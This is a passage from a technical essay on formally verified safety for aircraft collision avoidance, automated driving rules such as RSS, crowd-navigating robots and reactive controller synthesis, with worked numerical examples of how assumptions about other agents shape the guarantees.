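Any pilot who accelerates harder or climbs faster will be above this path. The intruder is therefore safe if it is always below, or far enough to one side of, the 500-by-100-foot zone around an aircraft on the path. (The researchers call the path the "nominal trajectory", but it is a bound on compliant behaviour and does not predict what the pilot will do.)

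The proof uses differential dynamic logic, so every choice in the model is adversarial. It covers every advisory inside the safe region and every acceleration that complies with the advisory. The intruder makes no choices, because the model uses the nominal assumption that it flies straight at constant speed. Jeannin and colleagues defend this on the grounds that most aircraft fly straight most of the time, so ACAS X ought to handle at least that case. They also assume that the system knows both aircraft's positions and velocities exactly, and that the pilot responds within five seconds with an acceleration of at least g/4, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. When an advisory strengthens an earlier one, they assume three seconds and g/3.

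The delay can roughly triple the time an aircraft takes to gain the required 100 feet. An aircraft in level flight that immediately accelerates upwards at g/4 reaches 1,500 ft/min, or 25 feet per second, in about 3.1 seconds, gaining 39 feet. It gains the remaining 61 feet in another 2.4 seconds, for a total of about 5.6 seconds. In the version with a delay, the pilot may do anything within set limits before complying. If the pilot first accelerates downwards at g/3 for three seconds and then follows the same advisory, the aircraft takes about 17 seconds in all to get 100 feet above where it started.

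### Where real advisories conflicted with the proof

Jeannin and colleagues compared the safe regions with run 13, a development version of ACAS X whose table has about 648.6 billion grid points. With a three-second pilot delay, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3% of the points), where the table's advisory fell outside its safe region but another advisory would have been inside its own. The other 97.7% includes every point at which no advisory could be proved safe, so it is not a safety rate.

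*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the comparison. It reports a check of the safe regions across about 196 billion states with no earlier advisory in force. Depending on the assumed delay and acceleration, 14.8 to 15.5 billion of these, or about 8%, were counterexamples. In another 10.4 to 13.5 billion, no advisory passed the check. Longer delays tended to reduce the number of counterexamples, because a state no longer counts as one if the pilot responds too late for any advisory to work. The lower count therefore does not mean that slower responses are safer.

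In some of the counterexamples, the advice was plainly bad. In one, the protected aircraft is climbing at 1,980 ft/min. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 ft/min. It is 4,000 feet away horizontally, and that distance is closing at 200 feet per second, so the aircraft will pass in 20 seconds. If neither pilot does anything, the protected aircraft rises 660 feet, the intruder sinks 500, and they pass 560 feet apart vertically. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot follows it by levelling off at g/4, the protected aircraft rises 68 feet and the intruder passes about 32 feet overhead. The FAA's team had independently found the same behaviour in simulation and was correcting it. In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues had traced a similar case to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and that finding also led to changes.

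This advice causes a near collision only if no later advisory corrects it. The designers objected that the analysis was too strict, because ACAS X deliberately starts with mild advice and strengthens it if the threat grows. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined an advisory as "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can make it safe. Under this definition, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumptions about the pilot.

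In one remaining case, both aircraft are descending and slowly closing, 300 feet apart vertically and 1,500 feet apart horizontally. The table advises the protected aircraft to keep descending, although an instruction to climb would have worked. The aircraft is already descending at 2,000 ft/min, and the strongest descent advisory requires only 2,500 ft/min, which isn't enough to get clear.

A counterexample doesn't prove that a collision will happen. The conditions are sufficient for safety, but nobody has shown that they are necessary, and in some geometries an advisory fails to meet them even though no near collision is possible. The comparison also covers only the grid points, while ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. Jeannin and colleagues describe this part of their work as a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

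### An intruder that manoeuvres

Two pilots who both want to avoid a collision can still get in each other's way. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen after TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, and air traffic control had given conflicting advice. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, therefore let the intruder choose its own movements. Their game is zero-sum, although real pilots are not opponents and a game in which each player has its own goal would describe them better. In simplified notation, the version with vertical manoeuvres is:

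    [( pick any advisory that passes the safety test;
       (pick a_o between −a_max and a_max)ᵈ;
       ( pick a_i between −c and c;
         fly: r′ = −r_v, h′ = −v, v′ = a_o − a_i )∗ )∗]
    (|r| > 500 ft or |h| > 100 ft)

Here r and h are the horizontal and vertical distances between the aircraft, and r_v is the speed at which the horizontal distance closes. The protected aircraft climbs relative to the intruder at rate v. Its vertical acceleration, a_o, cannot exceed a_max, and the intruder's, a_i, cannot exceed c.

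The dual gives the choice of a_o to Demon, the protected aircraft. The choice of advisory stays with Angel, the opponent, even though ACAS X is on board the protected aircraft. The theorem therefore requires every advisory that passes the test to work, whereas one would be enough if Demon chose.

The two loops give the intruder an advantage, because it can change its acceleration any number of times in the inner loop before the protected aircraft gets another turn. Cleaveland and colleagues chose this arrangement because ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration. They model this missing information by making the protected aircraft commit first, since the players in the game can see everything. This puts the quantifiers in the order ∃a_o ∀a_i. The same order made the climb-or-descend game unwinnable, but here the protected aircraft can still win because it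 can out-accelerate the intruder.

The winning strategy has two parts. The sign w is +1 for a climb advisory and −1 for a descent.

- Until the relative climb rate reaches the advised value, accelerate at w(a_lo + c).
- After that, accelerate at wc.

For a climb, the relative acceleration is a_o − a_i. In the first phase it is greater than (a_lo + c) − c = a_lo, whatever the intruder does, so the aircraft separate at least as fast as they would if the intruder flew straight. In the second phase it is greater than c − c = 0, so the relative climb rate can't fall back below the advised value. The old safe region therefore still works without any change, provided that v_lo now means a speed relative to the intruder. The one new condition is that the aircraft must be able to carry out the first phase:

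a_max ≥ a_lo + c

If the intruder can accelerate at up to g/8, the protected aircraft must accelerate at g/4 + g/8 = 3g/8 to still gain 100 feet of separation in at most about 5.6 seconds. If it used only g/4 while the intruder accelerated in the same direction at g/8, the relative acceleration would be just g/8. The gap would be about 63 feet after 5.6 seconds and would take 7.1 seconds to reach 100 feet. With only g/4, an advisory that was just in time against a straight-flying intruder would therefore lead to a near collision.

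If c is greater than a_max, the intruder is more agile than the protected aircraft, and no strategy can prevent every collision. An intruder that starts at the same height and climb rate can match whatever the protected aircraft does and stay level with it until they meet. The safety claim for such an encounter is false, so no proof of it exists. If c is between a_max − a_lo and a_max, the protected aircraft can still pull away, but more slowly than the safe region requires. The proof that uses this region then fails, although one with a different region might work.

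Another model in the same paper lets the intruder vary the horizontal closing speed between zero and a maximum, but not turn round and chase the protected aircraft. No model allows both kinds of manoeuvre at once, so the theorems do not cover an intruder that turns while it climbs.

### Time limits and two ways to win too easily

These models require each advisory to be safe forever, a drawback they share with the first comparison with the ACAS X table. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore also proved versions in which an advisory lasts for a limited time before another follows. Work towards these versions produced a real example of the problem with failed tests.

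The first models always allow the system to keep its current advisory, so Angel always has a legal move. The limited-time models remove that option because an old advisory should not continue unchecked. In the preprint of the same paper, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) point out that if no new advisory passes the safety test when the time runs out, the model has no further runs and the theorem is "vacuously true". The guarantee is then meaningful only until the first advisory expires. Their final models prevent this by requiring that a safe follow-up advisory exists before the system may issue the first one.

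The preprint's limited-time models with a manoeuvring intruder have a second gap, which is harder to see. In these models, the protected aircraft first announces an estimate c_o of how hard the intruder will accelerate, and the intruder must then pick a value strictly between −c_o and c_o. The rules require only that c_o is not negative, so the protected aircraft can announce zero. No number lies strictly between zero and zero, so the intruder has no legal move and the protected aircraft wins before any time passes. The published proof doesn't rely on this. Its strategy sets c_o to the true limit c, which makes the strategy informative even though the formula alone would be trivially true. Anyone who reuses the model should keep the strategy along with the theorem, or add the condition c_o ≥ c.

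The final models also need a more restrictive condition on the intruder. To plan for a reversal from climb to descent, the prover needs an upper limit on the protected aircraft's path as well as a lower one. The aircraft's acceleration relative to the intruder must stay between a_lo and an upper bound a_up, whatever the intruder does, so its own acceleration must lie between a_lo + c and a_up − c. This is possible only if a_up > a_lo + 2c. With the usual values of g/2 for a_up and g/4 for a_lo, c must be less than g/8, and the intruder in the numerical example narrowly fails to meet this condition.

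### What remains assumed

The two sets of proofs treat the uncontrolled choices differently. The last column describes the basic model with vertical manoeuvres.

| Uncontrolled choice | Jeannin and colleagues | Cleaveland and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory, among those that pass the safety test | For all | For all |
| Protected aircraft's acceleration | For all that comply with the advisory | There exists |
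| Pilot's reaction delay | For all up to a set limit, in one version | Nominal: none |
| Intruder's vertical acceleration | Nominal: zero | For all below c |
| Horizontal closing speed | Nominal: constant | Nominal: constant |
| Measured position and velocity | Nominal: exact | Nominal: exact |

The proof assumes the bound c. Cleaveland and colleagues consider it reasonable that the protected aircraft can determine c from the intruder's type. This requires knowing the type and having correct performance figures for it, including for small drones. The strategy also depends on measured speed, since overestimating it makes the pilot ease off too early.

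The two proofs make different assumptions about the pilot, as the second row shows. Jeannin and colleagues proved that every pilot who complies with a safe advisory avoids an intruder flying straight. Cleaveland and colleagues proved that some response avoids a manoeuvring intruder, so they assume less about the intruder but more about the pilot. ACAS X advisories specify a vertical speed, and the system's designers assume that pilots accelerate towards it at g/4 or more. A pilot who accelerates at exactly g/4 is therefore complying, but Cleaveland and colleagues' strategy requires 3g/8 against an intruder that can accelerate at g/8.

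The second phase is even less like normal flying. The pilot has to keep accelerating at c until the intruder's turns are over, in case the intruder is doing the same, and the basic model sets no limit on vertical speed. Twenty seconds at g/8 would add about 4,800 ft/min. The later models do limit vertical speed, but they assume the aircraft is told the moment its relative climb rate is about to leave the permitted range. A constructive proof contains the winning strategy, which engineers could in principle turn into controller code, but somebody still has to turn it into an instruction that a human pilot can follow within a few seconds.

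## Limiting the adversary to foreseeable behaviour

The aircraft proofs let the intruder manoeuvre as it liked, provided that its acceleration stayed below a limit. Cars need such limits even more, because they pass within a metre or two of each other all day. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. They then consider a car on a busy motorway with other cars in front, behind and on both sides. Any of these can swerve into it and it has nowhere to go, so none of its actions is absolutely safe. A rule against getting into such positions would keep the car in the parking lot. (An unlimited adversary could hit it there too.)

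In a hybrid game with such an adversary, the car's winning region is almost empty, however good the controller is. To prove the car safe, the modeller therefore has to limit what the other drivers may do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye base these limits on the duty of care in tort law, which requires "reasonable care" from anyone whose acts could harm others. They argue that human drivers already plan for a reasonable worst case, since planning for the extreme one would make driving impossible. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses the reasonable worst case in numbers.

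### The following distance

The simplest rule in RSS concerns one car following another in a single lane, where neither drives backwards. The front car travels at speed v_f and may brake at any rate up to B. The rear car travels at v_r and takes a time ρ to react. During that time it may accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b or more. The smallest safe gap is

    d = v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

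or zero if this comes out negative. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 4 m/s².

- v_r ρ is the distance the rear car covers during the reaction time at its present speed, which is 20 m.
- aρ²/2 is the extra distance if it happens to be speeding up at the time, which is 1 m.
- (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) is its braking distance. It is now travelling at 22 m/s, so it needs 484/8 = 60.5 m.
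- v_f²/(2B) is the front car's own braking distance. The formula subtracts it because the front car also moves forward before it stops.

The first three terms add up to 81.5 m. Comparing the two stopping points is enough if the front car brakes at least as hard as the rear one. In that case, once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

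The last term contains the only assumption about the other driver, and the answer depends mostly on it. The last column of the table gives the traffic one lane could carry if every car were five metres long and kept exactly this gap.

| What the front car may do | Safe gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold its speed | 1.5 m | 11,100 |
| Brake at up to 4 m/s² | 31.5 m | 1,970 |
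| Brake at up to 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| Stop dead | 81.5 m | 830 |

The first row needs a separate calculation because the front car never stops. The rear car gains 1 m on it during the reaction time and is then 2 m/s faster. It gains another 0.5 m while braking to match the front car's speed. This row uses the nominal reading of the front driver's choice, and the resulting 1.5 m gap would be dangerously small in real traffic. In the last row, the rear car treats every car ahead as stationary, an assumption Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject because it would prevent traffic from flowing normally.

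A wrong bound can lead to a collision. If the designer assumes the front car will brake at no more than 4 m/s² but it brakes at 8 m/s², a rear car that kept the 31.5 m gap and does no more than the rule requires will hit it at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h.

The rule also has to work over a whole journey. Under RSS, the situation is dangerous when the gap falls below d, and the rear car must then respond as the formula assumes until the gap is safe again. The proof is by induction over these dangerous episodes. Each begins at a gap of exactly d, which is enough for the response to succeed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises this part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, and proves that no collision occurs along the lane. The rear car's acceleration is also an adversarial choice in the rule, so the result covers any planner that respects the limits.

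### Who sets the bound

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values. A large B makes the assumption fail less often but makes the car more defensive. They think society should decide how to balance the two, though no single body has done so yet.

In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that any safety model for automated driving has to consider. In an overview, IEEE (2022) asks whether a driver approaching a pedestrian would consider that the pedestrian "could jump laterally into the road at moment's notice", or would rely on experience of what is reasonably foreseeable. IEEE (2024) published a separate recommended practice for choosing values for the standard's assumptions. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) tried out the standard's method by defining driving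 scenarios, working out which movements of other road users mattered for safety in each, and expressing the assumptions as numerical limits on those movements. The standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction, and the IEEE working group states that it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway. Where it gives no specific rule, the system must do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. It also sets minimum following distances, including 26.7 m at 60 km/h in Lexploria's copy of the text. With the reaction time and braking used above, the RSS formula gives 26.5 m at that speed if the front car brakes at 4 m/s², and 43.9 m if it brakes at 8 m/s². The regulation's gap is therefore enough for the harder braking only if the system reacts faster or brakes harder than the car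 in the example.

The regulation provides two mathematical models of the competent and careful driver for three kinds of motorway event. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that they are meant to separate preventable scenarios, where the system has to avoid an accident, from unpreventable ones. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tests both models in simulations of 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. One model generally braked later than the human drivers had, and it crashed in three cases. A regulator using that model would class those three cases as unpreventable, even though the human drivers had avoided a crash in each.

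In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum approved rules for fully automated driving, which require systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). CTV News reports that the forum voted twice on identical texts. One vote was under a 1958 agreement, whose members accept each other's approvals. The other was under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition and includes the United States, Canada and China. The 1958 version, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July giving members six months to object, after which the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them have done so. Under the 1998 agreement, each country must still add the rules to its own regulations, as the US road safety agency, NHTSA, explains in its *Notice and Request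 for Comment* (2026).

The new rules don't settle how to specify the competent driver. The proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the driver a "general concept" and asks manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it, without presuming that any approach is better than another. The forum was presented with a full guidance document in November. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring after release than on pass/fail tests. Consumer Reports (2026) objected that the draft's hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria for judging equivalence, and that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" without independent assessment. For now, manufacturers propose their own bounds,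 and how closely anyone checks them depends on the country.

### Promising only to be stationary

A modeller who distrusts detailed assumptions about other people can make fewer of them and settle for a weaker guarantee. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) let obstacles move in any direction and turn as sharply as they like, as long as they never exceed a known speed V. The resulting guarantee is only what they call passive safety, which means that the robot never touches anything while it is moving, so any collision happens while it is stationary.

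Let the robot's speed be v, its braking rate b and its greatest acceleration A, and let ε be the longest time between its decisions. It may accelerate only if its distance from every obstacle is greater than

    v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

This is the distance the robot could travel before stopping, plus the distance an obstacle could cover in the same time. Take a robot moving at 1 m/s, with A and b both 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, among people who walk at up to 2 m/s. It could take 1.2 s to stop. It would travel 0.71 m in that time and a person could travel 2.4 m, so it needs 3.11 m of clearance. With less clearance, it has to brake, which the model always allows.

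A robot that stops in the path of a cyclist satisfies passive safety even if the cyclist can no longer avoid it. Mitsch and colleagues call this going "kamikaze" and define a stronger property, passive friendly safety, which also requires the robot to leave obstacles enough room to stop, given their slowest reaction time and weakest braking. The formula treats the obstacle's choice as helpful, so it requires only that the obstacle *can* avoid the collision. If the obstacle keeps coming, it is to blame, and the robot still counts as safe.

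### The freezing robot

The clearance is hard to find in a crowd. A circle with a radius of 3.11 m covers 30 square metres. At a density of 0.8 people per square metre, it would contain about 24 people, so the robot in the example could do little more than creep.

In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied this problem for robots moving through crowds. A typical planner predicts where each person will walk, with some margin of uncertainty, and looks for a path that avoids them all. In a dense enough crowd it finds no safe path, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours. Trautman and Krause argue that even predicting each person's path perfectly would not help, because people walking close together may leave no gap for a robot. Human pedestrians get through because others make room for them.

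Their own planner starts with a separate probability distribution over each person's path and one over the robot's. It then lowers the probability of every combination of paths in which two people, or a person and the robot, come close to each other, and the robot follows its path from a likely combination. They tested the planner on recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, where it did about as well as the real pedestrians or better. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2015) reports 488 runs of a real robot among people. At densities approaching 0.8 people per square metre, an extended version of the planner did about as well as a human operating the robot by remote control. A planner whose model included no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A third planner used the dynamic window approach, on which the controllers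 that Mitsch and colleagues verified are also modelled, and was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

This is awkward for the worst-case approach because the robot needs people to respond to it, and no bound on how each person moves guarantees that they will. A proof that assumed they would respond would fail if somebody was looking at a phone. RSS has the same difficulty with lane changes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule that a car may change lane only if nobody behind would have to slow down, but reject it because the car would block traffic. Their rule lets the car move in when the driver behind has room to brake, so the guarantee that nobody collides depends on that driver braking.

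### Safety or blame

One objection to all these bounds is that the proof is no longer about safety. Under RSS, a car must never *cause* an accident, and the robot of Mitsch and colleagues counts as safe if it can never be to blame for a collision. But a person who breaks the bound and is hit by a car is hurt as badly as anyone else. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a related method that goes further, leaving out any move for which the other driver would be solely responsible, even if the move is physically possible. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) adds that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

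The wish to keep the proof simple also affects who gets the blame in RSS. RSS lets a car consider each neighbour separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits on its acceleration. This method would fail if a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, because the car ahead might be braking at the same moment. Partly for this reason, the basic rule doesn't require the front car to react to a car approaching from behind.

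The objection is right about many of these rules, but a bound need not refer to fault. Ordinary tyres on a dry road can slow a car at roughly 10 m/s². Putting that value into the formula gives a gap of 61.5 m, only 5 m more than for 8 m/s², and the assumption is then mostly about the physical limits of tyres. No such limit applies to what people around a general AI system might type or be persuaded to do. Fault and foreseeability also differ in the other direction. A driver who runs into an overturned lorry stops almost instantly, and a toddler who runs into the road has done nothing wrong. A designer who sets bounds by how often such events happen will choose different ones from a designer who sets them by fault.

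RSS's fifth rule requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, even when someone else has broken the rules and would be to blame. If a neighbouring car keeps drifting into its lane, the car must look for an evasive manoeuvre that doesn't breach its duties to other road users. It plans this manoeuvre on the nominal assumption that the neighbour will keep its current acceleration or, if the neighbour is slowing down, that it will brake to a stop. Nothing guarantees that such a manoeuvre exists or that the neighbour will behave as predicted.

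The best reply is to measure how often the bounds fail. If the proof is correct, every collision it covers involves a broken assumption, so collisions can't be more frequent than broken assumptions. Suppose front cars brake harder than the bound once in ten million hours of following, and every other assumption holds. The automated car then runs into the car ahead at most once in ten million hours, whoever is at fault. Traffic data can support this safety claim, provided that the automated car doesn't change how people drive. The reply works well for following a car in a lane but is weaker at a crowded junction, where the proof needs many more assumptions, few of which have measured failure rates.

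### Counting crashes instead

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has safety evidence that covers whatever other road users did, foreseeable or not, so it doesn't depend on assuming limits to their behaviour. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

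The figure is an average over the roads and situations Waymo's cars met, and a good average can hide a situation the cars handle badly. The same article reports that California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, after several cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around the patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so these events would not appear in a count of injury crashes.

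Another difficulty is that fatal accidents are rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate for human drivers at one per million hours, or one per 30 million miles at an average of 30 mph. Human drivers would have had about nine fatal accidents in the 270 million miles Waymo has driven, which is enough for a rough comparison. But they think the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, and testing that would take some 30 billion miles, over a hundred times Waymo's total. They add that even a small change to the planning software would mean repeating the testing. A proof that covers every planner within set limits would still hold if the changed planner stayed within them.

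A large fleet could also be used to estimate how often front cars brake harder than 8 m/s², a number that RSS lacks. The fleet's cars spend much of their time following other vehicles, and their sensors can record how hard those vehicles brake. Extreme braking is much more common than fatal accidents, so 270 million miles should be enough for the estimate.

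## Environments with goals of their own

The bounds on braking and walking speed limit what other people can do but don't account for what they want. Most drivers would rather not crash, and pedestrians make room for a robot partly because they have somewhere to go. Ignoring such goals may make it impossible to prove that a system is safe, even if it works well in practice. A proof that relies on them has to state what the other party wants, and the proof no longer applies if that party wants something else or pursues its goal badly.

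### Reactive synthesis and the answer "impossible"

In reactive synthesis, a tool constructs the controller instead of checking one that an engineer wrote. The engineer supplies a specification, usually in a temporal logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "at the next step". The tool returns a controller that satisfies the specification however the environment behaves, or reports that no such controller exists. It does this by solving a game in which the controller needs a winning strategy against an adversarial environment.

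Often no controller can guarantee that a specification is met when the environment is modelled as adversarial. *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (Raju, Ehlers and Topcu, 2021) describes a robot and a human who take turns moving around a shared workspace. The robot must stay out of the human's way and, when necessary, recharge by spending two time steps in a row at a charging station. But the human can always move into the robot's lane and force it to back out before it has charged, so no controller can guarantee both requirements. An engineer would still write a controller by hand, and it would work as long as the human occasionally left the lane clear for long enough for the robot to charge.

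Watching the human doesn't help, because an adversarial human can change habits at any moment. Raju and colleagues make observation useful by limiting the human's memory. They model the human as a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It needs one state for each lane it blocks and one more for returning to its starting place. A human with three states can therefore block only two of the three charging lanes, so the robot can safely try them until it finds the free one, but a human with four states can block all three. This requires no knowledge of the human's goals, but somebody has to justify the number of states, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that for a real person.

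### When the controller breaks the assumption

The more common remedy is to add an environment assumption A and require the guarantee G only if A holds, which gives the specification A → G. This formula is true whenever A is false, so a controller can sometimes satisfy it by making A false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares such a controller to a coach who promises to win a match provided no player gets injured, and who then injures one of the players.

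One of their examples fits on three lines:

- **Assumption:** Requests keep coming forever, but after each request there is no other until a grant.
- **Guarantee:** A grant follows every request at the next step.
- **Controller:** Never grant anything.

Suppose the environment makes a request and no grant follows. The environment must then either make another request, which breaks the rule against asking again before a grant, or stop, which breaks the rule that requests keep coming. An environment that never makes a request breaks the second rule too. The assumption A is therefore false on every run, which makes A → G true and the useless controller formally correct. The collision avoidance model in which the protected aircraft could announce a limit of zero, and so leave the intruder without a legal move, had the same defect.

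*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) describes a flight stabiliser that adds small forces to the pilot's own. It guarantees low jitter on the assumption that the pilot's inputs are well behaved. But those inputs depend on the forces already acting on the aircraft, so the stabiliser can satisfy its specification by provoking the pilot into breaking the assumption.

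GR(1), a widely used restricted form of specification, solves part of this problem. It requires the controller to keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. The controller that never grants then fails, because it breaks its guarantee one step after the first request, when the environment has not yet broken an assumption. The problem returns if the guarantee requires only that a grant follow *eventually*, because no finite delay breaks that guarantee.

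A designer can also swap the roles and check whether the environment can satisfy A whatever the controller does. If it can, no controller can force it to violate A. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong, and the assumption about requests doesn't meet it.

### Four demands on a controller

Satisfying A → G is only one of four things that Bloem and colleagues want from a controller:

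- **Be correct.** Fulfil the guarantee if the environment fulfils the assumption.
- **Don't be lazy.** Fulfil the guarantee as well as possible even when the assumption is false.
- **Never give up.** If the worst case is hopeless, still succeed in the other cases.
- **Cooperate.** Where possible, allow or help the environment to fulfil the assumption.

They illustrate laziness with a flight control system that must work if fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When too many arrive, a system that is merely correct may stop serving all of them. A better one would respond a little more slowly or turn away only the extra planes. The same example shows why a controller shouldn't give up. The system may be unable to handle so many planes if they all declare an emergency at once, but that is unlikely, and it should still handle them when they don't.

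The demands lead to different rankings of what can happen in a run. In the table, higher numbers are better, and only the order within each column matters.

| Outcome | Standard synthesis | Error-resilient synthesis | Cooperative synthesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption and guarantee both hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the guarantee holds | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Only the assumption holds | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
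| Neither holds | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Standard synthesis counts a run as a full success even if the assumptions about the environment and the system's guarantees both fail, whereas cooperative synthesis ranks such a run last. The cooperative ranking makes sense when the "environment" is another component of the same product, because a broken assumption then means that component is faulty. None of the eleven approaches that Bloem and colleagues compared in 2014 met all four demands.

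The 2015 method of Bloem and colleagues addresses all four by ranking whole controllers. It distinguishes between a condition that the controller enforces and one that merely stays possible, meaning that from every point of every run there is some continuation on which it holds. Combining these for A, G and A → G gives 14 levels of cooperation. The example is an IT provider who has promised that whenever a customer's computer breaks, the customer will eventually get either a new computer or a repair with free printing supplies. The provider assumes that traffic blockades eventually clear and that a technician who can reach the customer will eventually succeed. But the provider can also block the road. All five of these behaviours satisfy A → G:

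| What the provider does | What else this achieves |
| --- | --- |
| Blocks the road and delivers nothing | Nothing |
| Blocks the road and delivers printing supplies | G stays possible, as the computer may recover by itself |
| Leaves the road open and sends a technician with supplies | A and G together stay possible |
| Blocks the road and delivers new computers | G always holds |
| Leaves the road open and delivers new computers | G always holds and A stays possible |

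The levels are only partially ordered. Sending a technician is neither better nor worse than delivering computers behind a blockade, because sending a technician keeps the assumption possible and the delivery secures the guarantee. (In the model, deliveries get through a blocked road.) The synthesis procedure produces a controller that starts at the highest level it can enforce and moves up if the environment's behaviour makes a higher one available.

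For the flight stabiliser, requiring A to stay possible rules out a controller that leaves the pilot no way to fly smoothly, but it still allows one that makes smooth flying very difficult, because a single good continuation is enough to meet the requirement.

### Best effort and rational opponents

If no winning strategy exists, a designer can still ask for an admissible strategy, which is one that no other strategy dominates. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every environment strategy that the other succeeds against, and against at least one more. For goals that a run either meets or misses, an admissible strategy is also called a best-effort strategy. If a winning strategy exists, every best-effort strategy is winning, so the designer loses nothing by asking for one. If none exists, best effort guarantees only that the strategy is not dominated.

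A stronger guarantee requires an assumption about the environment's goal. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues, 2015) calls the fully antagonistic environment a "bold abstraction", since the environment usually has aims other than making the system fail. In the paper's assume-admissible synthesis, the environment has a known goal and uses only admissible strategies, meaning those not dominated with respect to that goal. The controller's strategy must also be admissible for its own goal, and must succeed against every such environment.

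A small game of theirs shows how these ideas differ. It can be pictured as a robot carrying parts for a colleague. The robot can park in a dead end or wait at a locked door that only the colleague can open. Beyond the door, it can go back and forth between the colleague's workbench and a charger. The robot's goal is to keep returning to the charger, and the colleague's goal is for the robot to keep returning to the workbench.

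| Test | Park in the dead end | Wait at the door, then go back and forth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds against every colleague | No | No |
| Satisfies "if the colleague's goal is met, so is the robot's" | Yes | Yes |
| Best effort | No | Yes |
| Succeeds against every rational colleague | No | Yes |

Parking satisfies the conditional specification because it makes the colleague's goal fail. It is not a best-effort strategy, because the robot never reaches the charger, whereas waiting succeeds whenever the colleague opens the door. Keeping the door locked forever is a dominated strategy for the colleague, who would never get any parts, so a rational colleague eventually opens it. If the colleague secretly wants the robot to stay outside, waiting is still a best-effort strategy, but it is no longer guaranteed to succeed.

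A robot that makes its best effort to reach a goal may take more risks if it also tries to save resources such as energy. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian, 2024) studies games in which a robot must reach a goal using as few resources as possible, with no assumption about what the human wants. Suppose a long route always reaches the goal and uses 10 units of energy, while a short one uses 3 but allows a human to block the robot forever. Neither dominates the other, so both are admissible, and an admissible robot may choose the short route even though the long one guarantees arrival. Muvvala and colleagues call such behaviour overly optimistic. They propose admissible *winning* strategies, which must also guarantee success from every point where this is possible, so the robot would take the long route. If success can't be guaranteed, as when someone can always move the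 bin that a robot arm is about to grasp, the robot keeps trying. A safety argument needs the extra condition because a robot that only "does its best" may give up a guarantee of success.

Rational synthesis instead computes strategies for all the parties at once. In one version, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so no party could do better by changing only its own. Bloem and colleagues find this unsatisfactory for components built by different people. In one of their examples, a sender must signal again and again, but never on two successive clock ticks, and a repeater must repeat each signal one tick later. If the sender signals every third tick, a repeater with a fixed three-tick rhythm works perfectly, and neither could do better by changing its strategy. But if the sender switches to every second tick, as its specification allows, the repeater fails. Assume-guarantee synthesis excludes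 this design and allows a repeater that reads and copies the signal, because it requires each component to work with every version of the other that meets the other's specification.

### A logic with two goals

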